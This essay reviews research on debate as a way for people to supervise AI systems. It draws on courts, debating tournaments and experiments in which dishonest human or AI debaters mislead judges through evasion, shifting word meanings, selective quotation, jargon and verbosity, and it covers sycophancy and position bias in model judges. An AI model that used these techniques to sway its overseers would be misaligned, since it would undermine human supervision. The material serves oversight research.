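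GPT-5-nano had one of the lowest persuadability scores but changed more than half its verdicts when only the order changed. A single argument also usually persuaded it. Stronger advocates rarely swayed it, mainly because it could not tell which case was stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 had similar scores but were much steadier, which suggests that they relied on their own analysis. A debate designer who chose a judge only because skilled advocates rarely swayed it could end up with one that decides almost at random.

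Having an advocate on each side did correct one error. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given its own earlier answer along with the opposing argument, it changed its verdict 55% of the time, compared with 11% when it was given the argument alone. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. When two advocates argue opposite sides, the model has no single user's view to adopt.

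### Legal content or presentation

A stronger advocate might win by finding a point the judge had missed or by presenting the same points more attractively. To see which mattered more, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments the real lawyers had used. If weak advocates had been losing because they missed important points, the summary should have helped them catch up, and persuadability should have fallen. It did fall for 14 of the 20 judges, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

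GPT-4o then argued against itself, with only one side given the summary, and GPT-5.1 did the same. Across the two advocates and four judges, the side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, though its share of wins was only 51% to 68%. The benefit was larger for GPT-4o, the weaker advocate. The comparisons are not independent, because they reused the same two advocates, but they suggest that content had some effect.

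Most judges were also easier to persuade in American cases than in Irish ones. Models probably know more American law, so they may have been responding to legal substance they recognised. There were only five cases from each jurisdiction, so the difference could also reflect the particular disputes.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100, barely more than they would have by guessing. Both graduates and the model judges rated GPT-5.1 highest, but the model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, while neither graduate placed it last. The model judges may have been responding to features that the graduates did not value. All four versions of Qwen3 also favoured the advocate who made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer, so a debater who learned to please Qwen3 by adding arguments would do worse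 before Gemini 3 Pro.

Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose cases with no agreed right answer, so their measure shows how far advocates moved the verdicts, not whether the verdicts became worse. They point out that a good legal judge should be open to persuasion, but not so open that the case goes to whoever has the better lawyer. If the stronger advocate wins by raising a decisive precedent, it is good that the judge could be persuaded. For debate, the study shows an advantage from technique but does not measure any advantage from arguing the true side.

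By contrast, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tests a defendant's emotional statement with no opposing advocate. Twenty language models played jurors with different political views in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without the statement. For most of the models, the statement left between 70% and 80% of verdicts unchanged. For 15 of the 20, it made the average verdict harsher. Emotional appeals evidently do not work reliably on these judges, although the simulated jurors also tended to treat defendants from backgrounds like their own more leniently.

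### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Courts have safeguards against deception that debate protocols often lack. Evidence rules keep some misleading material from the jury, and a witness who lies risks prosecution for perjury. An AI debater may lose the debate if its opponent exposes a lie, but it faces no separate penalty unless the designers add one. Damaška notes that evidence rules also exclude a good deal of relevant information, so an adversary court may decide on less evidence than a continental one.

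A criminal court acquits when the evidence is inconclusive, but most debate experiments require the judge to choose one of two answers or state a probability for each. A defence lawyer can therefore win by creating general doubt about every expert, while a debater who does the same may only bring the judge's estimate back to 50%.

Trials also serve purposes other than finding the truth. The legal ethicist Monroe Freedman regards protecting individual rights as an essential function of the adversary system, and on that view a society might keep the system even if another procedure found the facts more accurately. Debate has no comparable justification if it fails to help supervisors find the right answer. But the rewards in a debate can set the two sides more completely against each other than a trial does. Opposing lawyers sometimes both benefit from leaving a fact out, whereas in a zero-sum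 debate any omission that helps one side hurts the other.

Courts also rarely discover whether a verdict was correct. Damaška observes that researchers studying real trials have no independent record of events to check the outcome against. New evidence occasionally proves a convicted person innocent, but those cases are not a random sample, and wrongful acquittals are seldom discovered. Lawyers do learn whether they won, so they can learn from experience what persuades a jury without learning when the jury was right.

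## What competitive debating shows

Competitive debaters have no client and usually don't choose their side. The organisers announce a motion, such as "This House would allow prisoners to vote", and a draw or coin toss decides who defends it. Tournaments therefore offer thousands of contests in which skilled people argue for positions they may not hold. However, these contests have no answer key, since nobody can look up whether prisoners should vote.

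### How judges decide

At the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), four teams of two debate each motion, two teams for it and two against. They have 15 minutes to prepare, and each speaker talks for seven minutes. A panel of judges then ranks the teams from first to fourth. WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) asks judges to judge as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who follows the news, has no specialist knowledge and no opinion on the motion, and sees through fallacies. The manual acknowledges that perhaps no real person is like this.

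Judges track each important argument and check whether the other side answered it. An unanswered argument keeps whatever force it had when the speaker made it. In American policy debate, many judges follow a stricter convention and treat an unanswered, or "dropped", argument as conceded. After WUDC judges agree on a ranking, one of them explains it to the teams, citing specific arguments.

WUDC judges also keep to what the debaters have told them, unless a claim contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible. This limits the influence of a judge's own opinions, but it lets a false claim about an unfamiliar subject stand if the opponents miss it.

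Some formats are meant for judges with no debating experience. In Public Forum, an American school format, the Arizona school district CUSD80 tells judges to assess the arguments they heard, not the ones they wish the debaters had made. The Reagan Foundation asks judges at its competition to act as the average American voter and to lower the score of anyone who uses debating jargon.

### Whether consistent winners refute the case for debate

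A sceptic could argue that technique must decide debates, because organisers assign sides without regard to truth and the same teams keep winning whichever side they draw. On this view, those teams cannot owe their record to being right.

The second premise has some support. *Summary for Debaters*, a self-published analysis of 337 tournaments between 2020 and 2024, found that speakers' marks in the early rounds predicted the results of knockout rounds better than their teams' early wins and losses did. Skill evidently carries over from one motion to the next.

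The conclusion is too strong, though, because organisers look for motions that are, in WUDC's words, "equally winnable" for both sides. A judging guide from California State University, Northridge (CSUN) rules out cases that no honest, thinking person would oppose and cases that require knowledge an intelligent layperson would not have. A supervisor of AI systems would most need help with questions of the second kind. In the logistic model of a biased judge, a balanced motion sets the truth advantage close to zero, which leaves little but technique to decide the debate.

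Two motions from the 2023 world championships illustrate the difference. A team scores three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last, so the average is 1.5. One motion favoured a change of power from dominant political parties in developing countries with a history of ethnic or religious tension. According to WUDC's *Motion Statistics* (2023), teams supporting it averaged 1.48 points over 64 debates and teams opposing it averaged 1.52, which implies that an opposing team ranked above a supporting team in about 51% of comparisons. Another motion held that friendlier ties with China were in Taiwan's interests. Supporting teams averaged 1.08 points and opposing teams 1.92, so the opposing team ranked higher in about 71% of comparisons.

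Suppose a strong team ranks above a typical team on the other side 70% of the time when the motion is balanced. If skill and side combine as they do in the logistic model, the strong team would do so 85% of the time when arguing against friendlier ties with China, but only 49% of the time when arguing for them, which would wipe out its advantage. It would still average 67% over the two sides, so the effect of side would barely show in its overall record. The existence of consistent winners therefore shows that technique matters when the two cases are about equally strong, but it doesn't show that technique can overcome a much stronger case.

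The result on Taiwan also doesn't establish that the winning side won because it was right. The judges may have shared an opinion about China, or the opposing case may have been easier to explain. In the model's terms, tournament results combine the truth advantage with the judge's standing bias, and only questions with known answers can separate the two.

Debaters cannot always tell which side has the easier case. Some tournaments let teams veto motions. Parlance's *Motion Statistics* (2025) includes a motion that India should invest heavily in local sports over global ones. Thirteen teams vetoed it, seven assigned to support it and six to oppose it, yet the opposition won all ten debates that took place. When teams expect to lose, they avoid the debate. Edudrift's *Motion Statistics* records 19 vetoes from teams assigned to support a motion that American universities should comply with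 the Trump administration, and two from teams assigned to oppose it. Such vetoes remove some of the debates that would show how far skill can make up for an unpopular or weak case.

Skill may also make it easier to see which side has the stronger case. WUDC warns organisers that a motion can be balanced among novices but favour one side among experienced debaters, or the reverse. If experts find the best arguments on both sides, they can reveal that one side's are much harder to answer.

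### Side and speaking order

Overall results by side often look fair even when individual motions favour one side. At the 2025 World Schools Debating Championships, the proposing side won 120 of 230 preliminary debates, or 52%. In WSDC's *Motion Statistics* (2025), its results on individual motions range from 19 wins in 29 debates, on the prominence of celebrity feuds, to 9 in 29, on whether the Holy See should recognise China's underground Catholic church. The tournament software flagged the second result as imbalanced at the 5% level. But if all eight motions were balanced, chance would still produce at least one such result about a third of the time, so this is much weaker evidence than the 64 debates about Taiwan.

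Speaking order has a less consistent effect. The second opposition team gives the last speech in a WUDC debate, so the belief-adjustment model predicts an advantage for it. Over the nine preliminary rounds in 2023, however, that team averaged 1.45 points, slightly below the four-team average of 1.5. The first opposition team did best, with 1.75. The first and second teams supporting the motion averaged 1.48 and 1.32. In an earlier study of an elite tournament, by contrast, the second opposition team did well and the first supporting team did badly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that when AI models took turns in a debate, the second debater won more than half the time.

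The rules about the last speech may account for some of the variation. WUDC tells judges to ignore new arguments in the final opposition speech. The debating coach Caspar Arbeeny complains that in Public Forum, the team speaking last can slip in a new argument, which succeeds unless the judge notices that it is new. The other team has no chance to point this out. Public Forum teams that win the coin toss may choose speaking order instead of side, so a skilled team can choose whichever advantage it values more.

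### Expert judges and lay judges

The earlier study, *Comparing experienced judges and lay judges*, took place in 2014 at a tournament for 16 of the world's best teams. Each of the 20 preliminary debates had a panel of highly regarded judges and at least one panel of lay judges. The lay judges were staff and strong students who had no experience of competitive speaking and had received about half an hour of instruction. Every judge wrote down a ranking before discussing the debate.

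The experts often disagreed, and the three in each room never all began with the same ranking. The study's average scores imply that two experts on the same panel disagreed about which of two teams was better roughly 33% of the time. Lay judges disagreed 36% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance, and random rankings would disagree 50% of the time. Disagreement this frequent suggests that much of the error in a single verdict is random.

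Expert and lay panels reached the same final decision, or differed only in the order of two adjacent teams, in 44% of cases. Small differences added up over the tournament, and two of the four finalists would have finished eighth and ninth under the lay judges. Five rooms had two separate lay panels, which agreed with each other more closely than with the experts. That sample is too small to prove much, but the result is what one would expect if lay people share reactions that experienced judges learn to discount.

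Both groups favoured the second opposition team, the lay judges more strongly. The two groups watched the same debates, so the motion and the quality of the speeches cannot explain that difference. Experience seems to have reduced a systematic error without making individual judges agree much more often.

Experience does not remove other biases. Henson and Dorasil (2014), in *Judging Bias in Competitive Academic Debate*, analysed an American championship from 2004 to 2009 and found that judges favoured teams from certain regions and one side of the motion, but found no bias by sex. They suggest that these biases may explain why results often went in circles, with team A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Falkenstien, in *Rooting for the Home Team*, found that judges at the world championships favoured teams from their own nation. *The "dirty slate"* (2005), a thesis on parliamentary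 debating, found signs of political bias among judges who were supposed to put their opinions aside. Telling judges to be neutral is evidently not enough, so the warning about implicit bias on the National Speech & Debate Association's ballots, quoted in its *Culturally Competent Judging* (2024), may not be enough either.

### Conventions that restrain a bias or reward one

Tracking arguments on paper should protect a judge from giving too much weight to whatever she heard last. Having to give reasons makes it harder for her to reward a confident manner, because she must name an argument that won and explain how it survived the replies. But this can fail, and WUDC warns judges against settling on a result quickly and then constructing a justification to fit. Having to give reasons restrains a judge most if she must work through them before she decides. The smaller order effect among experts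 in 2014 is consistent with these benefits, but the experts differed from the lay judges in too many ways to attribute it to the conventions.

The dropped-argument rule also stops judges from dismissing an unanswered point merely because they dislike it. But it rewards debaters for making more arguments than their opponents can answer. Suppose a debater needs 15 seconds to make a claim and his opponent needs 45 seconds to refute one. In seven minutes he can make 28 claims, and she can answer nine of them if she does nothing else. Under the strict rule, she concedes the other 19. If both talk twice as fast, she concedes 38. Policy debaters speak far faster than people do in conversation, a practice they call spreading.

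WUDC's version of the rule weakens this incentive. The number of arguments does not count in itself, a speech too fast to follow cannot persuade, and a team may reasonably focus its rebuttal on stronger material and leave a marginal, implausible claim unanswered. However, the judge must then decide which claims were marginal or implausible, and her own beliefs can influence that decision. A strict rule protects the verdict from the judge's opinions but rewards volume. For AI debaters, the strict rule seems more dangerous because the AI persuaders that beat champion debaters made far more claims than people could.

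### What wins over an audience

In an Oxford-style debate, the audience votes before and after, and the side that gains more support wins. *Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) examined whether style alone decides the result in 118 of these debates. It found that the winning sides used stronger arguments. A statistical model that used only features of the speakers' language picked the winner 66% of the time. Adding the topics the speakers raised, and estimates of how persuasive each topic was, raised the model's accuracy to 74%.

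The improvement amounts to about nine debates, and "stronger" means more persuasive to an audience, not more likely to be true. Even so, the result is evidence that debates are not merely contests of style. The 66% may reflect the quality of the speakers' cases as well as their style, because Wang and colleagues found that some features of language were associated with strong arguments and others with weak ones.

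Audiences change their minds most on subjects they probably know least about. Open to Debate, which organises debates, reports a median shift towards the winning side of 15.3 percentage points on science and technology, compared with 7.6 on politics. The organisation suggests that people have more to learn about science and fewer firm opinions. People are also less able to notice when a speaker is wrong about science, and the size of the shift cannot show which explanation matters more.

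Scoring a debate by vote totals also hides how individual voters changed their minds. In *Winning a Debate*, O'Connell cites an example in which support for a motion rises from 20% to 30% while opposition falls from 60% to 40%. The supporters clearly win, but the totals could be the same even if everyone who originally supported the motion had become undecided. Experimenters who record each judge's verdict before and after a debate avoid this problem.

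### Debaters who persuade themselves

Random assignment of sides also lets researchers measure how arguing affects the debater. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele found in *Self-Persuasion* (2022) that experienced debaters at international competitions came to hold factual beliefs that suited their assigned side and became more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it persisted after an hour of hearing arguments from both sides and when the researchers paid ten times as much for accurate answers. An earlier version, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), reports that debaters also became more willing to donate money to causes in line with their side.

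An hour-long debate thus failed to bring two informed, intelligent groups back to the same view of the facts, although the only relevant difference between them was the side they had drawn. A judge should therefore not take a debater's sincerity as a sign that he is right, because he might have believed the opposite just as sincerely if he had drawn the other side.

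## Human judges in debate experiments

Researchers who study debate as a way to supervise AI systems run experiments on questions with known answers, because tournament debates have no answer key. In the earliest experiments, people served as both debaters and judges.

### Physics puzzles and ambiguous words

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI held debates about short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that one debater honestly defended the correct answer while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a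 case.

The judges in these debates struggled because the concepts were unfamiliar, not because any text was hidden from them. People supervising a more capable AI system are likely to struggle with unfamiliar concepts too. The team set a target instead of comparing debate statistically with a baseline, so the trials are better evidence of how debates go wrong than of how often they do.

Dishonest debaters often evaded questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them or replying with questions of their own, and the judge lost track of which objections they had answered. Some divided the problem up in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. If this framework became the basis of the debate, the honest debater seemed to do worse by attacking it than by presenting their own case.

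The team responded by making debaters focus on one disputed claim at a time, and the judge decided only the last and narrowest claim. This gave dishonest debaters a reason to use ambiguous words. In one debate, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floated in a tub of water. When the air escapes, the ice sinks lower, but the water level stays the same because the iceberg still displaces its own weight. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, which now takes up more space below the waterline. But the spill follows only if the phrase means the ice and the air together. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the opponent challenged by choosing the meaning that made that step hold.

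The honest debater could point out that the opponent was switching between two meanings, but explaining this in 250 characters to a judge who was new to the idea of displacement did not work reliably. Judges could not simply penalise ambiguity either, because honest debaters also lacked the space to be precise. But an honest debater gains nothing from switching between meanings, so in the logistic model of a biased judge, ambiguity is the more harmful kind of technique because it mostly helps the false side.

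Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination as a remedy. A debater can question a copy of his opponent from earlier in the debate, which cannot tailor its answer to the coming objection. If the answer is that "displacement" refers only to the ice, the honest debater attacks the second step. If the answer is that it includes the air, he attacks the first. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can approximate this by working in pairs, with one partner leaving the room and later answering without having heard the rest of the debate. The team thought the method helped in practice, but that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

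### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Other researchers gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues published two such experiments with human debaters, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. In a single-turn debate, neither side can respond to the other's claims or correct them. A second turn lets each side reply to the other's opening argument, but not to the other's reply.

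Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to end the debate. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancy sessions (p = 0.04). Debates also took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.0 for consultancy. Because the scoring rule deducted points for every extra round, the average judge in consultancy would have scored better by reporting 50% confidence at the start and stopping.

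The comparison was not fully controlled. The researchers introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they had begun collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed during the study. They report partial checks for these differences. The judges also learned the correct answer after every debate, so they could improve with practice in a way that is impossible when nobody knows the answer.

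The researchers then read every human debate and consultancy session in which the judge was wrong, and recorded the reasons. A single mistake could have several reasons. The percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancy sessions.

| What went wrong | Mistaken debates | Mistaken consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side did not present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
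| The dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

Rhetoric and style contributed to only two of the mistaken debates, but playing to a false intuition, which is also exploitation, contributed to seven. In three, the judge relied on superficial aspects of a debater's behaviour. The analysis leaves out correct verdicts, so the table would not include a judge who picked the right answer because its defender wrote more confidently. Training would still reward the defender for that confidence.

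In more than a third of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the losing debater had made a good argument, as the case for debate requires, but the judge overlooked it.

### How much the hidden text explains

In 91% of these debates, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%. Most of the improvement from there to 84% must have come from learning about the story, and a consultant could supply much of the same information. The difference between debate and consultancy is therefore a better measure of what the opponent adds.

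The advantage of debate in this experiment seems to come mainly from countering selective quotation. A dishonest consultant could quote only the passages that supported his answer, which was the most common problem in the consultancy sessions that judges got wrong. In a debate, the opponent could quote the missing passage. Debate did not help by showing judges more of the story, since they saw 3.5% of it on average in debates and 5.8% in consultancy. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test judges with strong opinions or cognitive biases such as confirmation bias.

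With GPT-4 arguing in place of people, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancy sessions. An opponent helps less when judges can already spot a deceptive consultant, and GPT-4 was bad at deceiving them. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended a right one (74%). Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

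Newer models and more careful prompting restored the advantage. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues used questions from the same collection of science-fiction stories, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and consultant. The model wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The table gives the accuracy of judges who had not read the story.

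| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges were 28 percentage points more accurate with debate than with no help. Hearing from a single consultant who was wrong half the time raised their accuracy by 18 points, and replacing the consultant with two opposed debaters raised it by another 10. Michael and colleagues also found a 10-point difference between a consultant and debate. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their decisions well.

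These judges were as accurate when they only read a finished transcript as when they could question the debaters. This is surprising, since a judge with a mistaken assumption should benefit from voicing it. The judges were also well calibrated in debates, and if anything too cautious. When they were at least 75% confident in a verdict on a transcript, they were correct 94% of the time.

When judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the honest side argued weakly, often after quoting the wrong passage. In consultancy, judges most often erred by failing to get a key quotation from a dishonest adviser. In both cases, judges had not seen the evidence they needed from the text.

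Khan and colleagues directly tested how much quotations matter, though only with a language model as judge. The judge was less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote than when they could do both. It was most accurate when they could only quote, so the debaters' own words helped the false side more than the true one.

The same paper contains the best-known evidence that persuasive skill can help judges find the correct answer. The researchers ran a tournament among 20 model debaters and rated each one separately on arguing for correct and incorrect answers. The gap between the two ratings, which measures the advantage of arguing for the truth, was larger for more persuasive debaters. Judges were therefore more accurate with more persuasive debaters, but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. These results also came from model judges, in debates where both sides could quote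 from a text that contained the answer.

### Adding a manipulation to one side

Liu and colleagues changed how one debater argued while keeping the rest of the debate the same, which none of the experiments above did. They used four short detective stories. In each, one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused the innocent character whom most readers of the story had suspected. The judges read only the debate.

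Each debate had six speeches. Both sides first described the case without accusing anyone, then argued for their suspect's guilt, and finally answered the other side's accusation. The researchers wrote one plain version of each debate and then used a language model to rewrite one side's last two speeches in one of four ways:

- Anchoring: the speaker picks a fact from the opening and keeps returning to it as the standard against which to measure everything else.
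- Fallacies: the speaker relies on one of seven errors of reasoning, such as distorting the opponent's position or pretending that only two explanations are possible.
- Jargon: the speaker puts ordinary facts into technical language, so that a witness's small slip about timing becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency".
- Verbosity: the speaker adds another supporting reason, with its own facts and explanation.

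The researchers applied each manipulation to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others, and wrote two versions of each. This made 16 manipulated debates per story and 68 debates in all, including the plain ones. They recruited 400 people online, each of whom judged one debate for $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. They excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast, which left 369.

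The main result is easiest to follow in terms of side A, which always spoke first.

| Manipulated side | Judges | Chose side A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| A | 148 | 66.9% |
| B | 149 | 49.7% |

Moving the manipulation from B to A raised A's share of the votes by about 17 percentage points. The researchers modelled the chance of choosing A as σ(*α* + *βX*), where σ is the logistic function, *α* is the general preference for A, *β* is the effect of the manipulation, and *X* is 1 if A's speeches were manipulated, −1 if B's were, and 0 if neither's were. They defined the average shift towards the manipulated side as

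Δ = ½[σ(*α* + *β*) − σ(*α* − *β*)].

With their estimates of 0.448 for *α* and 0.366 for *β*, this gives 8.6 percentage points, half the difference between the two manipulated groups. The 95% interval is 2.9 to 14.2 points, and a result this large would be unlikely if the manipulations had no effect (p = 0.002). The researchers registered this hypothesis before collecting the data.

All four manipulations moved votes in the expected direction: verbosity by 11.1 points, anchoring by 9.2, jargon by 7.2 and fallacies by 7.1. No individual effect was statistically significant, because only 72 to 76 people judged each manipulation. The data therefore cannot show which ones work, or whether some work better than others.

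The extra reason in the wordier speeches cannot explain the whole shift, because the other three manipulations averaged 7.8 points.

Compared with the plain debates, in which neither side's speeches were manipulated, judges chose A slightly less often when A's speeches were manipulated and much less often when B's were. Taken at face value, the manipulations helped only B, which spoke second. A may already have won over everyone it was likely to, or B may have benefited from using the technique in the final speech. But only 72 people judged the plain debates, so the difference between A and B could be due to chance.

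### Technique without a truth advantage

Judges chose the real culprit just over 51% of the time in both the plain and the manipulated debates. Manipulation did not reduce overall accuracy because the researchers assigned it to the true and false sides equally often. The published totals imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the culprit's accuser used manipulation and about 43% of the time when the innocent suspect's accuser did.

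In these debates, using a manipulation helped debaters, but being right hardly did. That would be bad for training, because the reward would teach technique and almost nothing else. However, the researchers had made the two cases very similar. Each side received the same number of reasons, a language model chose the best available arguments for and against both suspects, and both sides had to score at least 27 out of 30 for debating quality. Where the true side has much better evidence, a shift of 8.6 points might change few verdicts.

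The experiment also had no consultancy condition and no judges who decided without a debate, so it cannot show whether debate made people better or worse at identifying the culprit. It shows only that their verdicts depended partly on how one side argued.

The judges in the earlier experiments had more practice and more time than Liu and colleagues' participants, who had one practice round before the real debate and could not question the debaters or ask for another round. The whole session took about 15 minutes.

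### The side that spoke first

Accuracy was 63% when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. In the plain debates, the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. At face value, speaking order affected accuracy more than any of the manipulations did.

Each story appeared in only one order, although Liu and colleagues say that they balanced the order to estimate its effect without confounding. The culprit's accuser spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and second in those about a briefcase and a school trophy. The 22-point difference is therefore between two different pairs of stories, and the second pair may have been harder. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% for the quarterback to 29% for the briefcase. Separating the effect of order from that of the story would require debates about the same story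 in both orders.

The same problem affects their finding that judges sided with the manipulated speaker 67% of the time when he spoke first and 50% when he spoke second. Judges tended to choose the first speaker even without the manipulation. Compared with the plain debates, the manipulation seemed to gain more votes for the second speaker, whose share rose from 29% to 50%.

The judges' explanations give some idea of what misled them. In the necklace story, the thief's pointed heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet. Of the 34 judges who based their verdict on such physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Many of the others suspected a retired colonel because his large pockets could easily have hidden the necklace. Across all four stories, judges who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the rest 46%, but this does not show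 that attending to physical evidence helps. Nearly all the judges who cited it had read one of the two easier stories, and in the quarterback story, those who cited it did slightly worse than the rest.

### Noticing the manipulation

After giving their verdicts, the participants answered questions about bias, which the researchers defined as features of style, presentation or reasoning that might influence a judge. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% reported noticing bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain debate, so most of these reports probably had little to do with the manipulation. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% also identified the technique.

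Judges who correctly identified the side using the technique had voted for it less often than the other judges (48% compared with 63%, p = 0.014). Recognising the technique may have led them to discount the argument. But they were asked after giving their verdicts, and a judge who has just rejected one side's case has a reason to call that side biased. Asking beforehand would have alerted every judge to the technique, so this design could not separate the two explanations.

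Judges who recognised the manipulated side were no better at finding the culprit (52% compared with 51%). In half the debates the manipulated side was correct, and in those debates a judge who distrusts a speaker for using jargon will reject a true answer. Noticing a technique protects accuracy only if the judge then ignores it and assesses the rest of the argument.

Judges who said they were familiar with the particular bias followed it as often as other judges did, and those with experience of judging debates were no more accurate than those without it. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, whereas in Khan and colleagues' debates, high confidence had been a sign of accuracy.

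### Speeches selected to work

The researchers first showed each manipulated debate to six language models. They kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise they rewrote it and tested it again. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already swayed at least one model, and ordinary jargon or long-windedness might have a smaller effect.

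This selection makes the result more relevant to designers of debate training, because training would also keep whatever worked on a judge and discard the rest, over far more attempts. The speeches were chosen for their effect on models but also moved people, which suggests that a debater who learned to win over a model judge might acquire habits that work on human judges.

But the researchers told the debaters which techniques to use, so the experiment shows that judges are susceptible to those techniques, not that debaters rewarded for winning would discover them. Such debaters might find something more effective, or find that quoting the right clue wins more votes than jargon does.

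### Letting the opponent answer

The most important limitation is that debaters could not respond to their opponents' rewritten speeches. When the researchers rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's exactly as they had been in the plain debate. Even the plain rebuttals replied to a fixed summary of the opposing accusation, not to its wording. No debater could therefore object that the jargon added nothing or that the other side had set up a false choice. In the verbosity debates, nobody answered the extra reason, which a policy-debate judge would have counted as conceded.

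The case for debate depends on replies like the one that exposed the garage's £4,000 anchor. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a speaker introduces an anchor and the opponent gives a speech he had already prepared. Their result shows that an opposing case alone does not cancel a manipulation. It does not show whether an opponent who is free to attack the manipulation could cancel it.

An experiment to answer this question could use the same stories, each debated in both orders. One group of judges would read plain debates, and a second would read manipulated debates with a fixed opponent, as before. For a third group, the opponent would see the manipulated speech and could use the rebuttal however they liked, within the same word limit. If the shift towards the manipulated side disappeared in the third group, the rebuttal would have exposed the manipulation. If the shift stayed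 near 8.6 points, the manipulation would have exploited the judges' biases even though the opponent could challenge it directly.

A fourth group would read debates in which the opponent falsely accuses a plain speech of trickery. This group is needed because, in trial research on opposing experts, jurors who heard one expert criticise another's methods became more sceptical of good and bad evidence alike. If false accusations took as many votes from the accused speaker as true ones did, debaters would learn to make false accusations.

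The researchers would also need to compare accuracy in the second and third groups, because explaining a trick leaves a debater fewer words for evidence. An honest debater who uses 40 of his 100 words to object to jargon might remove the jargon's effect and still lose because he left out evidence such as the marks in the carpet.

Such an experiment would have to be larger than the original. Judging by the precision that Liu and colleagues achieved with 297 judges of manipulated debates, the second and third groups would each need roughly 520 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting that replies had removed the whole shift, and about 2,100 to have the same chance of detecting that replies had halved it.

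The order of speeches also needs care, because a debater who speaks last can save the manipulation for a speech that nobody can answer. The opponent would need a further turn to respond. The manipulating side should then have one too, because a debater trained to win would dispute the accusation. He might say that the technical terms were necessary and that his opponent had complained about them to avoid discussing the evidence, and the judge would have to decide whom to believe.

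## Language models as debate judges

Recruiting two thousand people for a single comparison is expensive, so experimenters can afford to run more debates when a language model is the judge. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls to test debate on nine sets of questions. Experimenters can also show a model the same debate in a different order, or with different instructions, without the first reading affecting the second.

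Model judges would also supply most of the verdicts in training, so their systematic errors would affect what the debaters learn even if no person shared them. Experiments on model judges test this part of the proposal directly but are weaker evidence about human judges.

### Length, position and confidence

Khan and colleagues found that their model judges favoured longer arguments, even when they were worse and less persuasive. The judges also favoured answers in certain positions. Their accuracy could change dramatically when the researchers swapped the answers' A and B labels without changing the arguments.

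Language models can also have trouble assessing long arguments, which is a separate problem from preferring them. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) asked models to rank the arguments in online debates and compared the results with a formal method that scores each argument by what supports and attacks it. With plain instructions, the models did best on short arguments and struggled with long ones. Showing them worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced this difficulty.

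Position bias also takes more than one form. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), GPT-3.5 tended to choose whichever side its instructions listed second. Experimenters can shuffle that order because it has nothing to do with the debate. *Debatrix* (2024) had GPT-4 judge four-team debates like those at the world championships. GPT-4 always chose one of the two teams in the second half, usually the one that spoke last. Lay judges at the 2014 tournament had also favoured the last team. The paper suggests that this team looked more convincing because it could refute the others without being refuted. Shuffling the speeches cannot easily fix this, because a reply makes little sense before the speech it answers.

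Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still have these biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges from two model families and found that stronger judges had less position and length bias, but still had some. Asking a judge the same question repeatedly added little when its errors were correlated, as one would expect systematic errors to be.

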